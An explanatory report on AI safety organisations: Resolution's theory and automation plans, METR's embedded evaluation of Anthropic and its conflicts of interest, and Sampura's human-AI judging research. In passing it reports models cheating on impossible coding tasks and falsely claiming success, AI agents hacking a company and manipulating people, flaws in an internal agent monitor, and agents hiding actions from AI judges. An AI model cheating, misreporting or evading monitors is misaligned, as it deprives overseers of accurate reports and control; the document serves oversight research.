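According to Reed, Irving's former DeepMind colleague Rohin Shah is less worried, because models will mostly train on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, and seizing power takes longer than that. Irving calls this "a completely wrong argument". A plan that takes years may consist of steps that each take less than a week, and drawing up the plan may also take less than a week. He concedes that an inability to plan far ahead might save us.

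### A debate too short to fail

Irving says there are at least three ways to study AI that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can experiment on the most advanced model available, as the labs do. They can design a small experiment that reproduces a problem they expect later. Or they can describe the future system mathematically and work out what would happen.

The first approach can mislead for some methods, such as debate. When two of today's models argue, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, so experiments with models cover only short debates. People can argue for hours over hundreds of points.

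Suppose that in each turn a debater defends an answer by breaking a claim into ten smaller ones, and the opponent picks one of the ten to challenge. After two turns the answer rests on 100 basic claims, and after six turns on a million. Suppose also that exactly one basic claim is false, which makes the answer wrong, and that the opponent has time to check 10,000 basic claims. To expose the false claim, the opponent has to know from the beginning where it is, because one wrong choice leads the debate away from it for good.

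In a two-turn debate, the opponent checks all 100 claims, finds the false one and wins. In a six-turn debate, the opponent can check only 1% of the million claims, so the wrong answer wins about 99% of the time. Failures start at the fifth turn, when the number of claims reaches 100,000, so a lab could run any number of two-turn debates without seeing one.

The problem is that the number of claims grows tenfold with each turn while the opponent's capacity stays the same. Researchers could study this now by allowing the opponent only 10 checks, so that it finds the flaw in a two-turn debate just 10% of the time. They could then try different debate rules and keep any that help the limited opponent.

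This is a simplified version of the obfuscated argument problem, which Barnes found in experiments with human debaters. Tests on the models of the time would probably not have revealed it.

The calculation also assumes that the opponent checks claims at random. A very capable model might be good at guessing which part of an argument is weak, in which case long debates might work. Irving wants a mathematical account of such a model, one that reasons quickly and draws on many useful heuristics, but nobody has one yet. Without it, theory can show how debate might fail but not how likely failure is.

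### The portfolio

The founders don't think any one line of research is likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several at once. Resolution says it wants principled reasons to believe that a model that behaves well in testing will also behave well on large, long real-world tasks.

One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms. None exists for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one. It plans to prove guarantees for methods such as debate by making assumptions about how training goes, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

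A guarantee could be true but useless if "enough" training meant more computation than all the world's computers could do. A method could also be safe at a stable end point that training never reaches in practice. Resolution hopes learning theory will help with the second problem by showing which end points training can reach.

Timaeus's specialty, singular learning theory, belongs to this part of the plan. It is a mathematical theory of learning in systems where many different internal settings produce the same behavior, as in neural networks. The founders hope to use it to find when during training an intervention would have the most effect. It can't determine what behavior to aim for. Oversight methods might do that, but they work better if researchers know what habits a model is likely to pick up. This is the founders' main example of why the two groups should share an organization. Separate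 nonprofits that exchange ideas every six months would do so only a few times if superintelligence is a few years away.

A third line of research concerns personas, the bundles of traits that go together in a model's behavior. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and it also began to praise dictators. Good traits may be linked in the same way, and the link might survive as models improve if training doesn't destroy it. Irving would like to save perhaps 1,000 snapshots of a small model as it trains and use them to map the points where it could turn toward good or bad behavior. Reed suggested that personas would be easier to study at a lab, which controls full-scale training. Irving answered that some of the important results came from small models that anyone can download, and that labs lack the theorists to explain those results.

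Resolution has since added a team for agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to reason about itself. The team's five initial members will continue the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying or stopping the race toward it is generally a higher priority.

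Irving expects full superintelligence within two or three years, so the objection applies directly to his plan. He hopes the mathematics turns out to be shallow. Very few people have worked on these problems, and the study of personas is only a year or two old, so a good definition might bring progress within six months or a year. He agrees that it would be "very rough" if the problem needs decades of deep theory.

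### Automating the research

Resolution is also relying on AI to do much of the work, which its founders think has only recently become feasible. Coding agents have improved quickly since late 2025, and AI recently disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Much of the work will be mundane, such as writing instructions for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, or getting one company's model to check another's.

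Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can often check whether a proof is valid. The founders claim that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They also want experiments to test the theories, so that there are two different ways to catch a false result.

Irving and Pfau co-wrote the best case against this plan. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI paper, argues that AI systems doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

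The main difficulty is that alignment research involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically unreliable. Researchers can't release a powerful model to see whether it does something terrible, so they have to measure something else and judge how relevant it is. A safety assessment has to combine many of these measurements. If three independent tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. But if they share a blind spot, all three could miss it one time in ten. Anyone who assumed the tests were independent could then underestimate the risk by a factor of 100, even if every individual result was correct.

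People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's to be harder to find. Models learn from human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Copies of a model share the same training, so they may all be wrong in the same way. A model can also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested. Current models are unreliable under pressure. In tests the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%.

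*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on UK AISI's alignment team, adds that what matters is whether alignment research can be automated as fast as research on making models more capable. Capabilities researchers can usually try something, see the result and adjust, but for some alignment questions that would be too dangerous.

More encouraging evidence came in August 2026 from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes experiments in which AI worked on ten known failures, with 28 experienced safety researchers for comparison. The failures all had public benchmarks or automatic tests, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to more open-ended work. Anthropic considers such problems a natural place to start, partly because success is measurable, and contrasts them with harder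 ones such as scalable oversight. Resolution wants to automate work on the harder problems.

A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether the assumptions describe a real neural network. The founders accept that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that models are worse at it than the best people, and that a proof about a toy system can never give full confidence. They plan to leave much of the choosing to people with good judgment. That seems right, but it will limit how fast the automated work can go. The founders say they aren't confident that automation will succeed in time.

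Tools for automating alignment research could also speed up AI research in general, a risk Gillen worried about before joining. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will make good use of existing models without improving them, but the post says the team's arrival is not an endorsement of everything else at Resolution.

### The case for staying outside the labs

The founders considered joining a lab, which would have given them access to models, good security and a view of how companies train their systems. They gave two reasons for deciding against it.

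The first was that they "might need to yell". If their research finds only obstacles to alignment, it will be easier to raise the alarm from outside. Irving has since said that the announcement put this badly, because it made yelling sound like something to do at the end. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles and successes continually and to celebrate both. Complexity theorists already do this. Some of their most famous results prove that whole families of methods can't settle the question of P versus NP, which is roughly whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Irving's revised version is more useful because other researchers can examine obstacles as they are published, whereas an organization that waits for an emergency to raise the alarm has to persuade people in a hurry.

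Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed Resolution in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, partly because it would be independent enough to raise the alarm about dangerous work at the labs. His support is encouraging, but it has no downside for Anthropic until Resolution raises the alarm about Anthropic's own work.

Resolution's reliance on frontier models could make it more hesitant to criticize the labs that build them. The founders expect the best models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods, and think labs may share them only with organizations that have invested heavily in security, if they can share them at all. A lab annoyed by a critical paper could delay access without giving a reason. This would do limited damage because Resolution needs the models mainly as tools. It could pay for public models or use a competitor's and would only work more slowly, whereas METR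 would lose access to the models it studies.

The second reason was to avoid "the pull to uniformity". The founders believe that safety research at the labs has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that even someone hired to do something different will drift toward urgent work on the next models. Irving thinks habit explains a lot of this. Experiments have worked well in machine learning for decades and give researchers constant small successes, so labs find it hard to take theory seriously. He says the labs used to dismiss it, and now say they want to do it but still don't.

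The best evidence for this second reason comes from Resolution. It funds theory that labs have neglected, and it hired a team whose leader openly doubts that the work will matter in time. Each research director will control their team's direction, culture and hiring. The founders admit that they too could be drawn to urgent work, and their short timelines make this more likely. Anyone who expects superintelligence in two years will find it hard to keep funding a project that needs ten years. Irving says that even then he wouldn't move everything into one approach, because the last million dollars spent on computing for a favorite project achieves less than the first million spent on another. He also expects people to still be arguing about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligent model.

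Those timelines resemble the labs' own, but he gives reasons for them that don't depend on having worked at one. Models are already good at tasks with checkable answers, companies are spending enormous sums on data for other tasks, and models are getting better at producing that data. Reed thought that collecting data for long, vague tasks such as running a company might take ten years. Irving agreed that it could, and hopes it does. He acknowledges that he is inferring some of what he says about how labs train reasoning models, because he was no longer at a lab when they began training them.

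He does not accept that superintelligence will arrive on the same schedule no matter who builds it. Asked when AI companies should slow down, he said "now", and added that fewer than ten people could probably make that happen by agreeing to it. He called the chief executives' preference for acting only together "a very convenient argument".

Resolution's plan to automate alignment research is close to the one OpenAI's Superalignment team had in 2023, but it adds theory and comes with more public doubt about whether it will work. It also depends on AI companies acting on its results. Ideally, Resolution would show that one training method fails in a simple setting and another works, and a lab would then try the better one at full scale. The founders say no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has changed how anyone trains frontier models, and Resolution hasn't either. If it finds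 mostly obstacles, it could present them to governments as a reason for slowing down, which Irving knows how to do better than most researchers.

### Hiring from a small field

Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of senior researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else. Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team have already lost senior staff to it. UK AISI may find them hard to replace, since Irving says it finds talented junior people much easier to hire than senior ones. Losing even one researcher to an organization that pays well above nonprofit norms would affect a group as small as ARC.

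Resolution also said at launch that it didn't plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. Its founders worried that this would leave fewer opportunities for young people with ideas of their own, whom they consider especially valuable if AI can do the routine work. However, Gillen's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later.

To limit the harm, Resolution has set aside a small part of its grant for research elsewhere, and says it will urge donors to support smaller groups. It intends to publish quickly and openly, except where a result could be misused, and to share its automation tools where possible. The security that labs require in exchange for access to their best models may limit both.

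Irving also hopes to recruit strong mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who are new to alignment, which would add to the field's supply of senior people instead of moving them between organizations. Hiring from the labs would also add to the supply of senior people at nonprofits. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at frontier AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects, and has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. Resolution can offer lab employees good salaries, but it says it won't match the labs' equity.

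## METR's recruits from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026

METR hired Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind in September 2026. The next month, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own employees had. Because METR was studying one of the labs its recruits had just left, their knowledge was unusually useful to it, but their ties to their former employers were also unusually awkward.

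### Why Benton left Anthropic

International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Benton and Engels moved into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. Engels joined METR's technical staff directly from Google DeepMind, unlike Geoffrey Irving, who worked in government first.

Benton managed Anthropic's scalable oversight team. His move to METR is a return to nonprofit work. Benton's *About Me* lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. He also worked on heuristic arguments at ARC, the organization METR grew out of.

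Benton had planned to explain his departure from Anthropic later, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from the company prompted him to write on September 11. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) predicted that AI agents smarter than anyone alive may exist within a couple of years and warned that "humanity may not survive this transition." Benton did not single out Anthropic. He blamed competition, which he said makes it too costly for any lab to invest enough in safety. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck.

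He wrote that many safety researchers at the labs feel trapped because less conscientious people will take over if they stop, and they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. His manager, Evan Hubinger, had much the same fear but drew the opposite conclusion about where to work. Hubinger had left MIRI for Anthropic in 2023 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

Benton mainly wanted outsiders to see more of the AI companies' work. He thinks just holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and that engineers could build the tools to do it. But the political will is missing, and companies that agreed to restrain themselves would risk antitrust liability. He doubts that the will can develop while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

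Benton chose METR over a theory group such as ARC or Resolution because the facts he wants the public to have exist only inside the labs. Like many of his former colleagues, he expects superhuman AI soon, but he doesn't think it is inevitable, calling it technology that "we are choosing to build". He wants the public to demand incident reports, minimum standards for safety frameworks and outside assessments. METR gets its access by agreement with the companies, so he is relying on their cooperation to show that such checks are possible. He hopes the public will then come to insist on them.

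### Employee-like access

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and their training. If companies agreed to limit their pace, the evaluators would be the main way to verify that they kept to the limits. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to the arrangement regardless of what other companies did.

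The access had begun by October 15, when Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would see this material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

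According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six METR employees company equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) adds that they have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analyses.

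METR had worked on weaker terms until then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic engaged them before the October announcement and could have stopped them from publishing anything. METR (2026) also drafted a summary of its tests of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, for the model's system card, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. The table compares these terms with those of METR's largest study of Anthropic, which came out between these two pieces of work.

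| METR's work, by publication date in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's account of misalignment risk, October 20 | The internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up research, November 5 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
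| Summary of tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, November 9 | The model through an API, and some company information | Could review and edit | METR approved the final text |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review that it could have blocked entirely, but it redacted a great deal from the study for which METR had seen the most. The number of redactions is a poor measure of how much a company interferes, because a report with none may only mean that the evaluators saw little that the company would want to remove.

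For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. ARC Evals did not have this right when it tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its November assessment, METR set out to estimate how much faster Anthropic now improves its models and how much of the change is due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also used employee surveys.

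*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and interviews. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. The most important records were scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic had scores for models it never released, and METR could date those models by the day most employees were able to use them. An outsider who watches only public launches can't do this, and may not know that a new model is already helping to build the next one.

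In METR's main analysis, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and make assumptions about the tasks' relative difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. That could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

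The change may also not last. Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. METR's overall estimate was about twice the old rate for tasks with a clear specification. It drew on more than the benchmarks, and most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

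It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now run far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question, and METR's answer of about 80% is a guess. Bot Mutiny notes that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

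METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This only partly answers Tadepalli, whose objection to the forecasts that relied on METR's estimate concerned the chips researchers use for experiments. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but the company dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Without such a check, outsiders depend on leaks, as they did with the Superalignment team's computing power.

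### A factor of two

Through its access, METR learned something that Anthropic had not told the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

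A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic chose the public wording, so readers would probably not have learned this from the company alone. Anyone who could read both versions and publish the comparison could have made the discovery, even without having worked at Anthropic. Lab experience is more likely to help in judging whether the internal figures mean what they seem to mean.

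Readers can't repeat that judgment because they can't see most of the evidence behind it. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss include estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. The team's disagreement makes this worse, because outsiders can't tell whether the majority or the minority read the evidence correctly.

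Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. Someone who fears a race between labs has reason to accept that argument, because publishing the details could speed up that race. But Anthropic alone decided what to redact, and a company could use the same argument to hide something merely embarrassing. METR can at least report that important evidence is missing.

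### Former employees as assessors

It is unclear whether Benton worked on the November assessment. He was still at Anthropic when it began, and Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's disclosures mentions no former Anthropic employee on the team. It mentions one conflict of interest, involving a team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

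*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) used this case to criticize AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's published conditions for independent evaluations. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. It omits recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, so METR could truthfully answer "No". METR disclosed the job talks anyway, and the fault lies with the standard.

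Tom Cunningham's case reflects worse on METR. He left OpenAI for METR in late 2025 and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI among others. Bak-Coleman found that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job. Scientific journals routinely require authors to disclose such ties. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. By that standard, until August 2030, METR would have to mention Benton's time at Anthropic in any assessment of the company that he worked on.

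American accounting rules require more than disclosure. Under Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, an accounting firm that hires someone from a company it audits is no longer independent if that person takes part in, or can influence, an audit covering any period when they worked for the company. Under the accountants' professional code, an auditor who is discussing a job with a client has to tell the firm and leave the audit until they have turned down the offer or stopped seeking the job.

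If both rules had applied to METR and Benton had taken part in the November assessment, METR would have broken them. The assessment compared Anthropic's progress up to October 2026 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and Benton worked at Anthropic during part of each period. The rules would also have required the team member with the job offer to step aside during the talks, but METR relied on a colleague's review instead.

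The accounting rule is also harder to apply to AI. A company closes its accounts each year, so a former employee can soon audit the next year's. But a model takes months to build, and its safeguards may stay in use much longer. If Benton assessed Anthropic in 2027, he could still be judging methods he had developed or his former team had recommended.

METR would also lose much of what it gains by hiring from a lab if the rule were strict. Benton knows Anthropic's records, habits and people better than any other company's, and the rule would keep him away from Anthropic. Even advising colleagues on which documents to request might count as influence. METR could still use his general knowledge of how labs work when it assesses OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but an assessor from a competitor also has a conflict of interest.

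That problem applies to Engels, whose former employer competes with Anthropic. It already affects other evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor, although Anthropic had invested in it the year before. Bak-Coleman points to a rule for writing medical guidelines as one remedy. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let panelists with ties to a competing product join the discussion, but not vote on the affected recommendations. A similar rule would suit METR. Benton could explain what an Anthropic document probably means, and colleagues who had never worked there could decide what to conclude from it.

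Shares in a former employer are a separate problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets a policy of recusing anyone with a financial interest in the organization being evaluated. Coxon left before any of his shares vested, but Benton had been at Anthropic for at least a year, and his post about leaving does not mention whether he owns any. METR's general policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and disclose any that remain in its reports.

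### Gyges's case against METR

The Associated Press described METR as "an independent monitoring group" in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026). SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, had rejected that description in September, after Amodei proposed embedding METR in Anthropic. Gyges considers METR professional and candid but thinks it is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a check on the company, which can also end the arrangement at any time.

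Gyges is right that the comparison with banks is misleading. Bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank, whereas METR's staff work for a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in. But the further charge that Amodei made the comparison to sabotage real oversight goes well beyond the evidence. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could have withheld its private risk report.

The most serious complaint is about METR employees' friendships with lab staff. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Each researcher METR hires from a lab adds to these ties. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw, and that the same standard should apply to the accountant's managers. METR discloses what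 it can't fix, but this is only a partial answer, because readers still can't tell whether an evaluator's friendships at Anthropic softened the report.

Evaluators with no ties to the labs would be hard to find, however, because the field is small and the people who understand how a test of an AI model can go wrong have mostly worked with one another. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said when METR's team moved in that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. METR could do this without losing anyone's expertise, and the review would be more convincing than its own disclosures.

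The complaint that METR is understaffed is correct if its job is to supervise all of Anthropic. METR tells the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and even with six people in the building METR could miss a great deal. But a small team can still answer a narrow question. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

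Gyges also argues that METR's refusal of cash from labs means little while it accepts free tokens, since tokens are the labs' main product and METR's may be worth millions of dollars. The strength of this objection depends on how METR uses them. In the November assessment, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyze data about Anthropic, much as an auditor uses a client's office and photocopier. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which is closer to accepting a donation. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing what each company's tokens would have cost.

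Apollo Research takes the opposite approach. It generally charges the companies it evaluates a fair market price, as accounting firms do, but won't accept work if the payment depends on the result. Outside its contracts, it also refuses grants and investments from those companies. This makes the financial relationship easier to see, though an evaluator that depends on fees has to worry about losing customers. METR can keep operating without a company's goodwill as long as its donors stay, but it would then have less to evaluate.

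Some of those donors' money is connected to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in the company, and Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that both sides expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's ban on donations from lab employees, as stated, does not cover investors. METR names more than a dozen other funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and UK AISI, and has a small contract with the European AI Office, so it is less exposed to any one funder than Resolution is.

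A funder's stake in Anthropic also doesn't necessarily create pressure for a reassuring report. The November assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, and investors may have liked reading that the company's models were improving twice as fast.

Gyges puts the least weight on the complaint that Anthropic has the power to remove METR, but it seems the hardest to answer. METR noted in the November assessment that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. So far, it doesn't seem to have lost any access over criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other flaws, METR found that the company had concluded too much from a staff survey with a flawed sample size and wording. Three months later, Anthropic let METR begin its most extensive study of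 the company.

Anthropic would also face some consequences for ending the arrangement. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But it could still replace METR with a more lenient evaluator without breaking the pledge. Gyges would have preferred a contract giving an auditor enforceable oversight powers, which the auditor could have used to insist on finishing the check of Anthropic's computing power.

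## Sampura Research and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

METR can't study a company that refuses it access, but two smaller nonprofits founded in 2026 need much less from the labs because they work on safety methods that any developer could use. Sampura Research, in London, aims to have people help AI systems check other AI systems. Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026 and started Sampura with Joshua Jacob, who had also worked at Google. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, aims to define safety mathematically and then design systems that meet the definition. Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI to found it with the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan.

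### The DeepMind study of human and AI raters

Jain worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, before he joined the company's safety team in 2023. He studied whether people and AI together can judge an AI's output better than either can alone. The team introduced the work in a blog post, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reported the full results in a paper of the same name.

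The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was accurate. DeepMind's AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The team ran the rater 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed to measure the rater's confidence.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online workers judged 75.1% correctly on their own and 80.6% when several voted on each sentence. But people did better on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the AI's runs agreed, scoring 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. The team used the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

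The team also tested nine ways for the AI to help people with the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did no worse when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, a one-round version of debate, made no measurable difference. The combined system reached 91.3% with votes from people who had seen the evidence.

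The modest gain discouraged some of the team. Jain moved off the team because he believed there was much more to find and his colleagues did not. He continued the research in his own time and spent some of his own money on computing.

Raising accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3% removes nearly 30% of the AI's mistakes, which would be useful in a system that checks millions of answers. However, when the team repeated the experiment with raters who had more practice, showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Combining the AI's verdicts with unaided human votes still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy.

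### Results beyond fact-checking

Jain then led two studies of whether the result holds for other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and online workers on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions on safety-related tasks, such as spotting a dangerous plan by an AI agent. Jain and Jacob were senior authors on the second study, along with researchers from UK AISI and Resolution.

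| Study | AI alone | Human vote | Effect of combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 1.6 points better than AI alone, or 3.6 with evidence |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 0.4 points better than AI alone |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | On average, 0.3 points worse than the better of the two |

The last figure is particularly discouraging because Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups and, for each, counted whichever rule for choosing between the person and the AI had worked best in the test.

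They still see a large opportunity. People were right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%. Some of that 12.7% must be luck, though, because on a question with only two possible answers, a coin toss is right half the time when the model is wrong, and no rule can predict when. The researchers had also picked tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement.

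Help from the AI made the problem worse. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the human vote was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet. Professional expertise may not protect people from this. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent that favored a randomly assigned option. They chose that option 86% of the time. The analysts weren't necessarily wrong, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, but they had added little judgment of their own.

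Jain's former colleagues seem to have been right that combining people and AI is harder than it looks. His best reply is that these studies relied on online workers, who earned $15 for about an hour's work in the latest study. Specialists with more time might catch mistakes that the workers missed.

### When the judge should call a person

Sampura wants to build better judges. A judge is a person, an AI or a combination of the two that decides whether an AI behaved correctly and as intended. Labs use judges to reward models during training and to look for bad behavior afterwards. Jain thinks including people from the start would leave models fewer judging mistakes to exploit.

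The simplest plan is for the AI judge to call a person when it is unsure. If it is 95% confident that one record of an AI agent's work is harmless but only 55% confident about another, it passes the first and sends the second to a person. But a record from an agent that hid its actions well could also get 95%, and then no person would check it. Confidence is also a weak signal in more ordinary cases. According to Shi and colleagues, Sonnet states higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

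Shi and colleagues suggest testing two remedies: showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, and asking for their judgment before they see any advice. They want these tests to include cases where the AI is confidently wrong. Sampura also plans a public leaderboard that compares hybrid judges with people and AI systems working alone. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI.

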